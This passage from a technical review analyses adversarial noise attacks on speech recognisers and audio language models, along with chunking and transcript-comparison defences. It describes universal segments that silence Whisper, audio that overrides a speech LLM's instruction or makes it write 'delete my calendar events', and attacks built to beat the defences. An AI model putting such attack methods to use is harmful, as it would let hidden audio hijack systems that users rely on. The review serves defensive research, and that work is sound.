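If adding the noise raises the influence of each of its 32 frames from 0.001 to 0.05, the bound rises from 0.032 to 1.6. Attention allows this increase because a frame's weight can rise steeply with its score.

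Results with random noise are also inconclusive. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information With Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) found that the sensitivity of simple convolutional networks to random noise grows in proportion to the size of the effective receptive field. That would favour a short effective context, but they explicitly studied typical disturbances, not the worst case. Flynn and Ragni, by contrast, found that background music did less harm to recognisers with longer context.

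Attacks that try to break the supposed limit would give better evidence of safety. A researcher could place noise more than two seconds from a word, optimise it with full knowledge of the model, and count only errors beyond that distance. If strong attacks failed on many recordings and models, effective context would be a reasonable guide to practical risk. A guarantee would require either an upper bound on influence for every permitted disturbance or the removal of the distant audio. The sliding-window version of HuBERT removes it, so audio outside the window cannot change the output if the program also normalises each window separately. This version's phone error is 1.8 percentage points higher.

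## How a short disturbance changes the rest of the transcript

A disturbance can change distant words by two routes. The first is through the encoder, which mixes frames, so the vectors for undisturbed speech change. The second is through the decoder, which makes a wrong decision because of the noise and then bases later text on that decision, even if the vectors for undisturbed speech stay the same. The encoder's receptive field limits only the first route.

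Most papers on attacks report only the final transcript, which makes it hard to tell whether a disturbance spread through the encoder or the decoder. How much a result shows about the encoder therefore depends on the decoder used with it.

### One wrong letter in four decoders

Suppose a speaker says "top of the hill", and a brief noise over the first sound makes the recogniser write "hop" instead of "top". Suppose also that the noise doesn't change the encoder's vectors for the rest of the sentence. "Of" and "off" sound similar, and the frames for the second word give "of" a probability of 0.8 and "off" 0.2. These numbers and those below are invented for illustration.

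Greedy CTC decoding takes the most probable symbol at each frame. The later frames have not changed, so their symbols don't change. The result is "hop of the hill", with one wrong word.

Many CTC recognisers add a separate language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The program searches for the sentence with the highest combined score, here the product of the two models' probabilities. Suppose the language model gives "top" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a sentence and "hop" 0.001. It gives "of" a probability of 0.6 after "top" but 0.01 after "hop", where "off" has 0.1. If "the hill" scores the same in every case, the chosen sentence depends on how much probability the CTC model still gives "top" when the noise is present.

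| Transcript | Score in millionths, noise leaves 10% for "top" | Score in millionths, noise leaves 0.01% for "top" |
|---|---|---|
| top of the hill | 480 | 0.48 |
| hop off the hill | 18 | 20 |
| hop of the hill | 7.2 | 8.0 |

A language model can repair a local error or spread it to other words. With the weaker noise, it restores the correct word and the transcript has no errors. With the stronger noise, it adds a second error, writing "off" instead of "of", even though the audio for that word is intact and its frames favour "of" by four to one.

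A transducer's output also depends on what it has already output. At each frame, it combines the encoder's vector with the state of its small recurrent network, which now reflects "hop" instead of "top". It then outputs a symbol, or a blank that moves it to the next frame. The altered state can make "off" more probable, or make the blank more probable and drop the word. The transducer still passes through every frame, so "the" and "hill" can appear if the encoder's vectors for their frames outweigh the altered state.

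An attention decoder can go wrong in more ways. The word "hop" changes both the probabilities of the next token and the query that determines how much weight each frame gets, so the decoder may skip part of the audio or repeat it. It may also write the end-of-text token straight after "hop", which leaves out the other three words. The noise can also affect the last word directly, without an earlier mistake or any change to the other frames, because the decoder can give weight to the noisy frames while it writes any token.

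### A single altered phoneme

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure how a short disturbance affects neighbouring words. They attacked commercial and open-source recognisers as black boxes, using only the transcripts that came back.

In one experiment, Abdullah and colleagues removed the weaker components of the sound from a single phoneme and left the rest of the sentence untouched. The phonemes lasted 31 milliseconds on average. The sample had 240 recordings, containing 7,600 phonemes, from TIMIT, a collection made for speech research. The researchers expected the damage to spread because many recognisers use the words already transcribed to infer the next one.

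They compared the transcripts with and without the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts contain the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The average was 0.36 for Wit, a Facebook service, 0.40 for DeepSpeech 1, 0.70 for DeepSpeech 2 and 0.78 for Google's standard recogniser. From these figures they estimated that, in a ten-word sentence, one altered phoneme can make Wit mistranscribe the next seven words, while Google's recogniser gets only two words wrong.

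That estimate relies on cosine similarity, which ignores word order, so it can't show whether the wrong words came before or after the altered phoneme. Different kinds of damage can also get similar scores. For a sentence of ten different words, replacing six of them gives 0.40, while deleting eight gives 0.45. An average of 0.36 could come from transcripts that each lost about two thirds of their words, or from a mixture of intact transcripts and completely wrong ones. Both published examples for Wit are completely wrong. One 11-word sentence was transcribed as "nope", and another sentence was transcribed as "stop".

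An example from Google's recogniser also shows that errors can spread backward. Changing the first vowel of "choreographer" turned "then the choreographer must arbitrate" into "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". The recogniser lost the two words before "choreographer" but transcribed the two after it correctly.

DeepSpeech 2 gives the best hint of an encoder effect. It uses CTC and was tested without a language model, so words already transcribed could not influence later ones. Its similarity of 0.70 corresponds to about three replaced words in ten, but a phoneme normally belongs to only one word. If the estimate is roughly right, the other errors came through the encoder, whose bidirectional recurrent layers connect the whole sentence. However, the evidence is thin, because one wrong letter or space can split a word or join it to its neighbour, and a few badly damaged transcripts could lower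 the average.

### Three decoders with the same encoder design

Lu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in 2021. They attacked three recognisers with the same encoder design, a 16-layer Conformer, but different decoders (attention, transducer and CTC). For each model and each target text, they computed a single four-second noise meant to work on any recording. They either overlaid the noise on the start of the speech or placed it before the speech, and did not try to hide it.

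The attack counted as successful only if the transcript exactly matched the target, which was either empty or "thank you". The two figures in each cell are for LibriSpeech's clean and harder test recordings.

| Decoder | Added, empty | Added, "thank you" | Placed before, empty | Placed before, "thank you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.4% / 99.7% | 98.7% / 99.5% | 99.5% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
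| Transducer | 14.7% / 19.0% | 1.9% / 2.8% | 41.2% / 47.4% | 35.7% / 37.8% |
| CTC | 3.3% / 4.8% | 0% / 0% | 1.3% / 1.0% | 0% / 0.1% |

The attention model was by far the easiest to control and needed the least noise. When the target was an empty transcript, the noise placed before the speech had a peak about one thirty-fifth as high as the speech peak. For the other two models, the noise peak was more than half as high as the speech peak. In an example that Lu and colleagues plotted, the decoder's attention weights were concentrated on the start of the recording. The decoder output the target text and then the end-of-text token, without reaching the rest of the speech.

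Longer target transcripts were much harder to produce. With noise placed before the speech, the attention model transcribed 67% of the clean recordings as "to be or not to be", but only 1.6% as the longer target ending in "that is the question". This is consistent with an attack on the decoder's choices, because the decoder has to make only one wrong choice to output an empty transcript, but many in a row to output a long sentence.

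For the transducer, the position of the noise made a large difference. Noise added over the speech rarely produced an empty transcript if the recording lasted longer than the four seconds of noise. Noise placed before the speech produced empty transcripts at nearly the same rate for short and long recordings. Lu and colleagues suggest that this noise leaves the recurrent network in a bad state before the speech begins, which disrupts the alignment between frames and text.

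The CTC result is the most informative about the encoder. A Conformer's self-attention covers the whole recording, so the architecture allows noise at the start to turn every later frame into a blank. Lu and colleagues optimised the noise for that outcome, but it occurred in only about 1% of recordings. The transducer, which has the same encoder design, returned an empty transcript for more than 40%. Because each model was trained separately, most of that difference must come from the decoder or from how training with that decoder shaped the encoder. These results cover only small models, with about 10 million weights each, and one noise for all recordings. A noise computed for a single recording might affect later frames more.

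Plain silence produced a similar pattern. When Lu and colleagues placed four seconds of digital silence before the clean recordings, the attention model's WER rose from 4.9% to 11.9% and the transducer's from 2.6% to 4.5%, while the CTC model's stayed at 3.6%. Part of attention decoders' vulnerability to material at the start of a recording therefore does not depend on adversarial noise.

However, a model that is harder to force into producing a chosen transcript can be easier to disrupt in general. In another test, Lu and colleagues optimised a noise to cause as many errors as possible. When they added it to clean recordings, the WER was 106% for the CTC model, 88% for the transducer and 76% for the attention model, which reverses the order of resistance found with a chosen transcript.

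It is unclear whether the CTC errors spread beyond the noise. The noise lasts four seconds and the test recordings average 7.4 seconds, so it covers at most 54% of the audio. If the remaining speech was transcribed correctly and words were spread evenly, substitutions and deletions could add at most about 54 points to the WER. The other 52 points would have to be insertions, nearly one extra word for every word under the noise. Noise can produce strings of short false words, but the encoder may also have let it cause errors in the clean speech. A count of errors by position would have shown whether this happened.

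### Whisper's empty transcripts

In 2024, Raina and colleagues used only 0.64 seconds of noise to stop Whisper from transcribing a recording. They computed a separate segment of noise for each Whisper model using LibriSpeech, and each segment also worked on at least 92% of recordings in three other collections: TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short sentences read by volunteers.

The success rate depended on the length of the segment. At 0.16 seconds, or eight encoder frames, it was close to zero for every multilingual model. The smaller and English-only models were generally easier to silence with shorter segments.

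A noise segment computed for one Whisper model did not work on another. The segment for the smallest multilingual model silenced none of the recordings on the three larger models, and the segment for the medium model failed on all three smaller ones. Training one segment against several models at once helped only for some combinations. Every Whisper encoder attends to its whole 30-second window, so the receptive field was the same in each case. This receptive field makes the attack possible, but whether a particular segment works depends on the trained weights.

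Raina and colleagues optimised the noise to make the decoder output the end-of-text token first. When that token comes first, the transcript is empty, even if the encoder's vectors still contain everything needed to transcribe the speech. Three further results suggest that the vectors do retain much of the speech.

For the few recordings that still produced text, the smallest multilingual model deleted 85% of the words in the transcripts without noise and substituted only 2%. The medium model deleted 44% and substituted 3%. Most of the remaining words were therefore unchanged, whereas one would expect many wrong words if the noise had scrambled the vectors for the speech. These recordings are unusual, though, because the attack partly failed on them.

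The multilingual models can transcribe speech or translate it into English. A token selects the task, and only the decoder receives it. Raina and colleagues also took the segments they had computed for English transcription and tested them on translation from four languages.

| Whisper model | English transcription | From French | From German | From Russian | From Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
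| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Each figure is the share of recordings for which the model output no text. With the noise that made the medium model output nothing for nearly all English transcriptions, the model still produced some translation for about nine in ten French recordings. If the noise had removed the speech from the encoder's output, a different task token could not have restored it. But the language changed along with the task, and the encoder may respond differently to the noise when French follows it. Transcribing the same French recordings would have shown whether the task or the language made the difference.

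Raina and colleagues also used the size of the derivative to measure how sensitive the first output token was to each part of the audio. When the attack on the medium model succeeded, the token was far more sensitive to the noise than to the speech, with averages of 3,371 and 143. When the attack failed, the averages were 314 for the noise and 803 for the speech. Because the derivative covers both the encoder and the decoder, it would be large whether the decoder gave weight to the noise's own frames or the encoder had spread the noise into the speech frames.

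### Attacks on audio language models

By 2025, researchers were applying the same methods to systems that use a large language model as the decoder. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes short audio segments that silence such a system or override the written instruction given with the audio, making the system perform a different task. Both attacks worked in more than 95% of cases.

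The same paper describes segments that suppress the output only for speech with a certain property, such as the speaker's gender or the language. To suppress output selectively, the system has to combine information from the segment with information from the speech. Either the encoder or the language model could do this, so the selectivity does not show which one the attack used.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked the encoder more directly. They studied Qwen2-Audio, which passes the output of a Whisper encoder to a language model. For their untargeted attack, they left the language model out of the optimisation and looked for noise that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech.

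They added this four-second noise to 2,000 LibriSpeech clips of the same length. Measured against the system's own transcripts of the clean clips, the word error rate was 55% at the higher of two loudness limits and 28% at the lower. Random noise of similar strength gave 21% in both cases. Many of the errors were fluent sentences with little connection to the original. For instance, "How asked Padma" became "How do you think about the dress code?"

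The experiment shows that changing the encoder's output can be enough to spoil the text, but it gives little evidence of how far a disturbance reaches because the noise covers the whole clip. The encoder's output could give more. It has 750 frames, half as many as a Whisper encoder produces for its 30-second window, so a four-second clip probably occupies about 100 frames and padding fills the rest. Any change in the padding frames well after the clip would have to come from audio seconds away, but Sadasivan and colleagues report only the effect on the text.

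The targeted attacks made the system write commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in every trial. The noise was the only audio in those tests, so there was no speech elsewhere in the recording for it to affect.

### Real-time attacks in 2026

Xie and colleagues attack speech that is still being spoken. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds and uses a language model, Llama 3, to predict what the speaker will say next. It then uses the audio and the predicted text to compute noise for three seconds of speech it has not yet received. This takes about 0.6 seconds on average. At its strongest setting, the attack produced about three times the WER of the best earlier attack under the same real-time limits, and the predicted text accounted for up to 20 percentage points of the WER.

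In this study, "real-time" describes the attacker. The main target model, wav2vec 2.0, still processes the complete recording with full attention, so the noise could in principle affect words spoken before it as well as after it. The model's CTC output also makes it useful for studying how noise spreads through the encoder, because with greedy decoding any error well outside the noisy window would have to come through the encoder.

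The overall WER of 35.6% is compatible with mostly local damage, since the window covers about 40% of an average recording. That WER pools the words of all recordings, so long recordings count for more. When Xie and colleagues instead averaged the WER of each recording, the result was as high as 49.6%, so short recordings tended to have higher WERs. We would expect this if the damage stayed near the window, since three seconds cover a larger share of a short recording. It doesn't prove that the damage was local, because the encoder might also spread damage more easily within a short recording.

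In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested an attack prefix of about one second on 13 open-source recognisers, including models with CTC output, attention decoders and language-model decoders. The attack has three modes, which provide different evidence about how far from the prefix the output can change.

In the prompted mode, the recogniser transcribes the noise prefix as a phrase chosen by the attacker and then transcribes the speech as usual. This succeeded in 97.6% of cases on average. The added phrase can mislead a program that summarises the transcript, but the attack doesn't require the noise to affect how the recogniser transcribes distant audio.

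The targeted mode replaces everything the speaker says, and it succeeded in 93.4% of cases on average. The disturbance therefore changes the transcript of speech at other moments, but in models that generate text token by token, the first few tokens the decoder outputs may explain this. Through a loudspeaker and microphone, the average success rate was 91.5% for the prompted mode and 89.5% for the targeted mode.

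The untargeted mode is the most relevant to the encoder because its prefix is chosen to push the encoder's internal vectors away from their usual values. This mode raised the average WER to 118%. In a recording of ordinary length, one second of noise transcribed as extra words could not cause that many errors unless the decoder kept repeating itself. However, the average covers several types of decoder, and attention and language-model decoders can themselves spread one error over the whole text.

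### How to separate the routes

A useful control is to leave the noise in place, give the decoder the correct words so far at every step, and check whether the next correct word is still the most probable. In the "top of the hill" example, the experimenter replaces "hop" with "top" before the decoder chooses the second word. If the decoder then chooses "of", the first error caused the second. If it still chooses "off", either the vectors for that part of the speech have changed or the decoder is giving weight to the noisy frames.

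When noise silences Whisper, the model's first error is to end the transcript before writing any text. An experimenter could supply the correct first word and let the model continue. If it then transcribed the rest of the sentence, the empty transcript would have depended on that one early error. If it stopped again immediately, the noise would be affecting later decisions too.

Another control compares the encoder's vectors. The experimenter runs the encoder once with the noise before the speech and once with silence of the same length, so that the speech keeps its position. The distance between the two vectors for each speech frame then shows how far the noise has spread and how strongly. Exchanging parts of the two outputs would show whether that change matters:

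| Vectors for the first 0.64 seconds | Vectors for the speech | What an empty transcript would show |
|---|---|---|
| From the run with noise | From the run with silence | The decoder's access to the noise frames is enough |
| From the run with silence | From the run with noise | The changes carried by the encoder are enough |

Both combinations might silence the model, since the routes can operate at the same time. Only the second row tests the encoder's receptive field.

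Researchers have run parts of these controls. Abdullah and colleagues compared every layer of DeepSpeech 2 for original and altered audio, and found that the relative difference was largest in the convolutional layers and shrank in the recurrent ones. But they used recordings of single words, altered throughout, and gave one figure per layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether a change spread through time. Sadasivan and colleagues based their attack on the distance between encoder outputs, but they added noise to the whole clip. The papers by Sadasivan, Lu, Raina and their colleagues don't report a test that keeps the earlier text fixed or exchanges the vectors.

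With greedy CTC, noting where the errors fall would be enough without such an intervention, because the output stage cannot carry an error from one frame to another. The recordings of Xie and colleagues already have untouched speech before the noisy window and, if they are long enough, after it. In wav2vec 2.0, the positional convolution reaches about 1.28 seconds to each side, so errors beyond that distance from the noise would have to come through attention or through normalization over the whole recording.

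## Defences that cut the audio into separately processed pieces

A program can cut a recording into chunks and run the recogniser on each one separately. Noise in one chunk then cannot change the output for another, however wide the receptive field is, because the recogniser does not receive both chunks together. This works with an existing recogniser without retraining, but the chunks are independent only if the program makes the cut early enough and they share nothing afterwards.

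### Where to make the cut

An encoder with full self-attention and 20-millisecond frames turns a ten-second recording into 500 output frames, each of which depends on all ten seconds of audio. Sorting those frames into five groups of 100 therefore does not isolate the groups from one another. A program can isolate the pieces by cutting the waveform into five two-second chunks and running the encoder on each chunk separately, so that no attention weight connects one chunk to another.

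Cutting the spectrogram into chunks isolates a disturbance almost as well as cutting the waveform. With 25-millisecond windows every 10 milliseconds, the last frame before the cut and the first frame after it share 15 milliseconds of sound, so a click in that overlap enters both chunks. The overlap hardly matters in practice, but a mathematical guarantee has to account for it.

Even after a clean cut, other parts of the program can reconnect the chunks.

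| What the chunks share | How a disturbance crosses the cut | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A scale computed over the whole recording | A loud sound changes the input values in every chunk | Normalise each chunk separately |
| Overlapping audio | Noise in the overlap enters both chunks | Avoid overlap, or count both chunks as affected |
| Stored results from earlier audio | Noise in one chunk can change later ones | Clear the stored results at each cut |
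| Text from earlier chunks | A wrong word changes the decoder's later choices | Start the decoder afresh for each chunk |
| One decoder for the joined encoder outputs | The decoder can carry an error across the joins | Decode each chunk separately, or use greedy CTC |
| Cut points chosen from the audio | Noise in a pause can move a cut, which changes what the other chunks contain | Fix the cut points in advance |

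Streaming recognisers often store results from old audio so that they do not have to process it again. Like the chunk mask described earlier, these stored results let a disturbance in one chunk change the output for later chunks, even though engineers describe both systems as working in chunks.

The way the program joins the results can also let a disturbance in one chunk affect the text from another. Greedy CTC decoding avoids this, but an attention decoder that receives the joined outputs of all five chunks can still give weight to the noisy frames or end the transcript early. For a model like Whisper, the program would have to restart the decoder for each chunk and join only the texts.

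An engineer can test for all these connections at once by replacing one chunk with loud noise and checking whether the outputs for the other chunks change. If the chunks are independent, those outputs stay exactly the same. The noise should be loud because a faint noise may have an effect too small to notice.

### A half-second burst in ten seconds of audio

With independent chunks, counting the outputs that a burst can reach becomes simple. The formula for convolutional stacks still applies, with the chunk length c in place of the receptive field and the distance h between chunk starts in place of the jump. A burst of p samples touches at most

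⌈(p + c − 1) / h⌉

chunks. At 16,000 samples a second, a 0.5-second burst has 8,000 samples and a two-second chunk has 32,000. If the chunks do not overlap, the limit is ⌈39,999/32,000⌉ = 2 of the 5 chunks. If a new chunk starts every second, so that each one overlaps half of the next, there are 9 chunks and the burst touches at most ⌈39,999/16,000⌉ = 3.

If a ten-second recording is cut into five two-second chunks that are processed separately, a half-second burst of noise that starts at a random moment has a 21% chance of crossing a cut. The text for an affected chunk can be entirely wrong, so the burst can spoil the text for two seconds of speech, or four if it crosses a cut. Shorter chunks reduce this damage. With half-second chunks, the same burst can spoil at most one second.

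The limit applies only to a single burst. An attacker who can split the same half-second of noise into five 0.1-second bursts can place one in every chunk.

Overlapping the chunks improves recognition near the cuts, where speech would otherwise have no context on one side. A program can extend each chunk into its neighbours and keep only the output for the middle, but it then processes more audio, and each burst can reach more chunks. The figures below are for the 0.5-second burst, away from the ends of the recording.

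| Chunk length | New chunk every | Least context on each side | Chunks touched, at most | Output that can change | Audio processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 s | None | 2 | 4 s | 1 × the recording |
| 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 3 | 3 s | 2 × |
| 3 s | 1 s | 1 s | 4 | 4 s | 3 × |
| 4 s | 2 s | 1 s | 3 | 6 s | 2 × |

In the second row, overlap reduces the worst case from 4 seconds to 3 because the program keeps only one second of output from each chunk. Longer margins add context but bring in more noise. Overlap also gives the program several readings of the same moment, and some defences use a vote among such readings to prove a limit on the damage.

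A full-length perturbation is present in every chunk, so the number of chunks it touches is no measure of safety. Cutting the audio removes only the effect of noise in other chunks. In the earlier example with 370 frames, a cut that removed every frame more than two seconds away would eliminate their combined effect of up to 0.17 on an output, but the central frame's effect of 0.2 would remain, as would the effect of the frames in between.

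### Chunking as a defence

Shao, Villalba and colleagues proposed this kind of cut as a defence, and named it, in *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR* (Interspeech 2022). They focused mainly on full-length targeted attacks.

Researchers give two reasons why cutting the audio should help against adversarial attacks. First, these attacks are tuned over hundreds of optimisation steps and may fit one exact calculation so closely that they fail when the program divides the audio differently. Second, if the model's receptive field covers the whole recording, the attacker can spread the noise that controls one output across all of it. Cutting the audio puts some of that noise in other chunks, where it can no longer affect that output.

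Shao and colleagues define the chunks with a partition function, which lists where each one starts and ends. The division can be fixed or change at random on each run. They recommend the random version against an attacker who knows about the defence, but all their published results are for fixed lengths. The program runs the encoder on each chunk, joins the resulting probabilities into one sequence, and passes it to a single decoder. A decoder that uses earlier text can still carry an error from one chunk into the next.

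The two recognisers tested had the same 12-layer Conformer encoder and were trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. One was trained on whole utterances with lattice-free maximum mutual information (LF-MMI), a method that raises the score of the correct transcript relative to its competitors. The other was trained with CTC and limited access to later audio, so that it could transcribe live speech.

For the streaming model, however, the "chunk size" sets only how much later audio each output can use. The model was trained with all the earlier audio available, and Shao and colleagues warn that its chunk sizes are not comparable with those of the other model. Its pieces therefore appear not to be independent, and noise at the start of a recording can still affect everything after it. Only the LF-MMI results come from audio cut into separately processed pieces.

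### The attack

Shao and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the attacker computes how the loss for the target sentence changes with every audio sample, and moves each sample by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss:

x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇_x L) )

The clipping keeps every sample within ε of its original value. The loss L is small when the target sentence is probable. Shao and colleagues set α to 1.5 ε divided by the number of steps, so a sample can reach the limit if it keeps moving in the same direction.

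They used five settings: three with 7 steps and limits of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and two with 500 steps and limits of 0.01 and 0.1. In one example, the true sentence was about a heavy storm, and the target was "when she could get no money to buy drink with she sold his furniture". Seven steps with the loosest limit produced nonsense at an SNR of 2.9 dB, where the noise is almost as strong as the speech. With 500 steps and the same limit, the transcript matched the target except for one word, "heavily" instead of "could", at an SNR of 19.8 dB. The noise was weaker probably because many of the small steps reversed one another.

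In all five settings, the attacks aimed to produce a target sentence. Shao and colleagues did not test an attack optimised to cause as many errors as possible, though the 7-step attacks did little more than cause errors.

### What cutting did to the attacks

A good defence keeps the WER against the true text low, so that the recogniser still gets the speech right, and raises the WER against the target text, which shows how far the attacker is from success. In the table below, the attacker computed the noise on the full recording without knowing about the defence. The last three columns are for the 500-step attacks.

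| Model and chunk size | Clean speech, true text | Limit 0.01, true text | Limit 0.01, target | Limit 0.1, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-MMI, whole recording | 4.9% | 64.4% | 87.0% | 42.1% |
| LF-MMI, 6 s | 8.0% | 65.3% | 91.7% | 70.4% |
| LF-MMI, 4 s | 10.2% | 64.9% | 91.7% | 69.0% |
| LF-MMI, 3 s | 12.4% | 62.2% | 92.1% | 76.9% |
| LF-MMI, 2 s | 28.9% | 69.8% | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| Streaming CTC, whole recording | 2.7% | 87.1% | 70.8% | 19.0% |
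| Streaming CTC, 2 s | 4.4% | 69.3% | 86.6% | 37.5% |
| Streaming CTC, 0.64 s | 4.4% | 63.1% | 89.4% | 50.9% |
| Streaming CTC, 0.32 s | 5.3% | 63.6% | 88.4% | 55.6% |
| Streaming CTC, 0.16 s | 7.6% | 61.3% | 98.2% | 61.1% |

Cutting the audio made it much harder to produce the attacker's sentence. For the LF-MMI model under the strongest attack, the WER against the target rose from 42.1% to 86.6% with two-second chunks. But cutting did not restore an accurate transcript of the speaker's own words. Under the attack with the 0.01 limit, the LF-MMI model still got about two thirds of the words wrong at every chunk size. The streaming model's WER fell from 87.1% to 61.3%, which is too high for a usable transcript.

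Cutting the audio made the LF-MMI model less accurate under the 7-step attacks. At the smallest noise limit, its WER against the true text rose from 22.2% with the whole recording to 41.8% with two-second chunks, while the streaming model's rose from 24.9% to 29.8%. These attacks did not depend on coordinating the noise over the whole recording, so cutting the audio removed useful speech context but little that the attacker needed.

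Even without the defence, the strongest attack left 19.0% of the target words wrong on one model and 42.1% on the other, whereas Carlini and Wagner had reached every target exactly on an older recogniser. Shao and colleagues expect their defence to do better against attacks with more steps, because a disturbance fitted more closely to the full recording should be easier to break, but they did not test this.

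The error rates also appear to be based on only about 225 words, since nearly all of those measured against the true text are multiples of 1/225. The 100 test recordings should contain about 1,800 words. If only 225 were counted, each word changes the WER by 0.44 percentage points. The large changes in the table are too big for a few words to explain, but the difference between 4.4% and 5.3% on clean speech would be two words.

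It is also unclear which of the two proposed reasons explains the result. A finely tuned attack can fail after almost any change. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, rounded every audio sample to a multiple of 256, which does not cut any connection across time. On LibriSpeech, this also reduced the distance between attacked transcripts and the true text to 28% of what it had been. The chunks in Shao's experiment have unaltered samples, so any change in their output must come from the missing audio. But that audio contained both noise and speech, and losing the speech alone might have disrupted the attack. A useful control would leave the recording whole and remove only the noise outside each chunk.

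### When the attacker knows the cuts

Shao and colleagues repeated the strongest attack on the streaming model, this time limiting later audio during the attack as well. The figures are the WER against the target sentence, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Later audio the defended model can use | Noise computed with the whole recording | Noise computed with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 37.5% | 13.4% |
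| 0.64 s | 50.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.32 s | 55.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.16 s | 61.1% | 20.4% |

Without a defence, the figure was 19.0%. An attacker who knows the setting therefore does about as well as against the undefended model, and somewhat better at two seconds, so nearly all the protection in the middle column depended on the attacker not knowing it.

The attacker does not always need to match the model's exact time limit. Noise computed for a two-second limit reached 18.5% against a model with a 0.64-second limit, almost the same as noise computed for the correct limit.

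Shao and colleagues read these results more favourably. They report that the WER against the target, averaged over all four settings of the defended model, rises from 24.8% for noise computed with two seconds of later audio to 34.1% for noise computed with 0.16 seconds. (The four published figures for 0.16 seconds average 38.1%.) They conclude that short chunks provide some protection by forcing the attacker to use less context. But most of the pairs in these averages are mismatched, and an attacker who knows the setting has no reason to choose a mismatched one.

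Random cuts might be harder to beat, since the attacker cannot know them in advance. But the attacker can optimise the noise for many different cuts at once. Shao and colleagues did not try this, but the history of a related detector, described below, suggests it can work.

### The price of short chunks

On clean speech, the LF-MMI model's WER rose from 4.9% with whole recordings to 12.4% with three-second chunks and 28.9% with two-second chunks. Cutting through words could account for much of this increase. An average LibriSpeech test recording lasts 7.4 seconds and has about 18 words. Splitting it into two-second chunks takes three cuts, which would raise the WER by about 17 percentage points if each cut caused one word error. By the same estimate, the increase would be 11 points for three-second chunks and just under 6 for four- and six-second chunks.

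The measured increases were 24.0, 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 points, in the same order. Damage at the cuts would be enough to explain the increase for chunks of three seconds or more. For two-second chunks the increase is larger than the estimate, so it probably also comes from the lack of context or from inputs much shorter than those the model was trained on, both of which Shao and colleagues give as causes.

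The streaming model was trained with limited access to later audio and performed far better. Its results on the complete LibriSpeech test sets are also more reliable than those on 100 recordings.

| Later audio available | WER, clean speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 3.53% | 8.52% |
| 2 s | 3.78% | 9.38% |
| 0.64 s | 4.06% | 9.98% |
| 0.32 s | 4.30% | 10.55% |
| 0.16 s | 5.88% | 12.01% |

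With 0.16 seconds of later audio, the model makes about two thirds more errors on clean speech than with the whole recording. It still keeps all the earlier audio, so a model that processes chunks independently and loses the earlier audio at every cut would probably do worse. A sliding window increases HuBERT's phone error by only 1.8 percentage points, but this is a poor estimate of the effect of fixed chunks. The window moves along with the output and always includes two seconds of earlier audio, while the first word in a fixed chunk has none.

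Training on short chunks would probably recover part of the loss, as it did for later audio in the streaming model, but the defence would lose the advantage that it can be added to a finished recogniser. Adversarial training, a different defence that adds attacked recordings to the training data, also has drawbacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a small recogniser trained on five hours of speech. It reduced one attack's success rate to 30% but raised the WER on ordinary speech from 10.7% to 19.8%. The training took about ten days on six graphics processors.

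### Comparing the beginning with the whole

Four years before the chunking defence, Yang and colleagues used a single cut to detect attacks. Their program transcribes the whole recording and then only the beginning, for example the first half. It compares the partial transcript with an equally long piece from the start of the full transcript. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it reports an attack.

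A recogniser can usually transcribe the first half of a sentence without the second, so for ordinary speech the transcript of the first half alone should nearly match the start of the full transcript. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the full recording gave "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". When an attack had made the full recording come out as "this is an adversarial example", the first half alone gave "thes on adequate". The samples in the first half were the same in both runs, so the text changed because the later audio was missing.

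The detector tests whether the text before a cut depends on audio after it, but does not repair the transcript. It also needs longer speech, so Yang and colleagues did not apply it to one-second commands such as "yes" and "stop".

They tested it on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 50 recordings each from LibriSpeech and Common Voice. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they cut each recording in the middle and used the WER between the two texts as the score, the AUC was 0.930 on LibriSpeech and 0.936 on Common Voice. Comparing characters instead of words gave 0.933 and 0.916. They also trained a small recurrent network to recognise attacked recordings directly, but its AUC was only 0.645 and 0.712. The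 cut-based detector also caught every example from an attack that hides commands in songs.

### Yang and colleagues' own attacks on the detector

Yang and colleagues then tried to defeat the detector, using full knowledge of how it worked. In one attack, they added noise only to the first part of the recording, hoping that the recogniser would output the target sentence both with and without the unaltered remainder. The attack succeeded for only 2% of the recordings.

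In another attempt, they attacked the two parts separately and then joined them. Each part worked by itself, but the joined recording no longer produced the target sentence. Joining the parts left every sample the same and changed only the neighbouring audio, so this failure is good evidence of influence across time in DeepSpeech, whose recurrent layers run in both directions. Similarly, in chunking, noise computed for the whole recording stopped working on the pieces.

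The most successful attempt optimised one noise for both runs at once:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · [ loss(x + δ, target) + loss((x + δ)_k, target_k) ]

Here (x + δ)_k is the first fraction k of the attacked audio, and target_k is the matching first part of the target sentence. The attacker now also tries to control how the beginning is transcribed. The table shows how well the detector recognised these attacks with the WER as its score.

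| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Cut the detector used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.607 |
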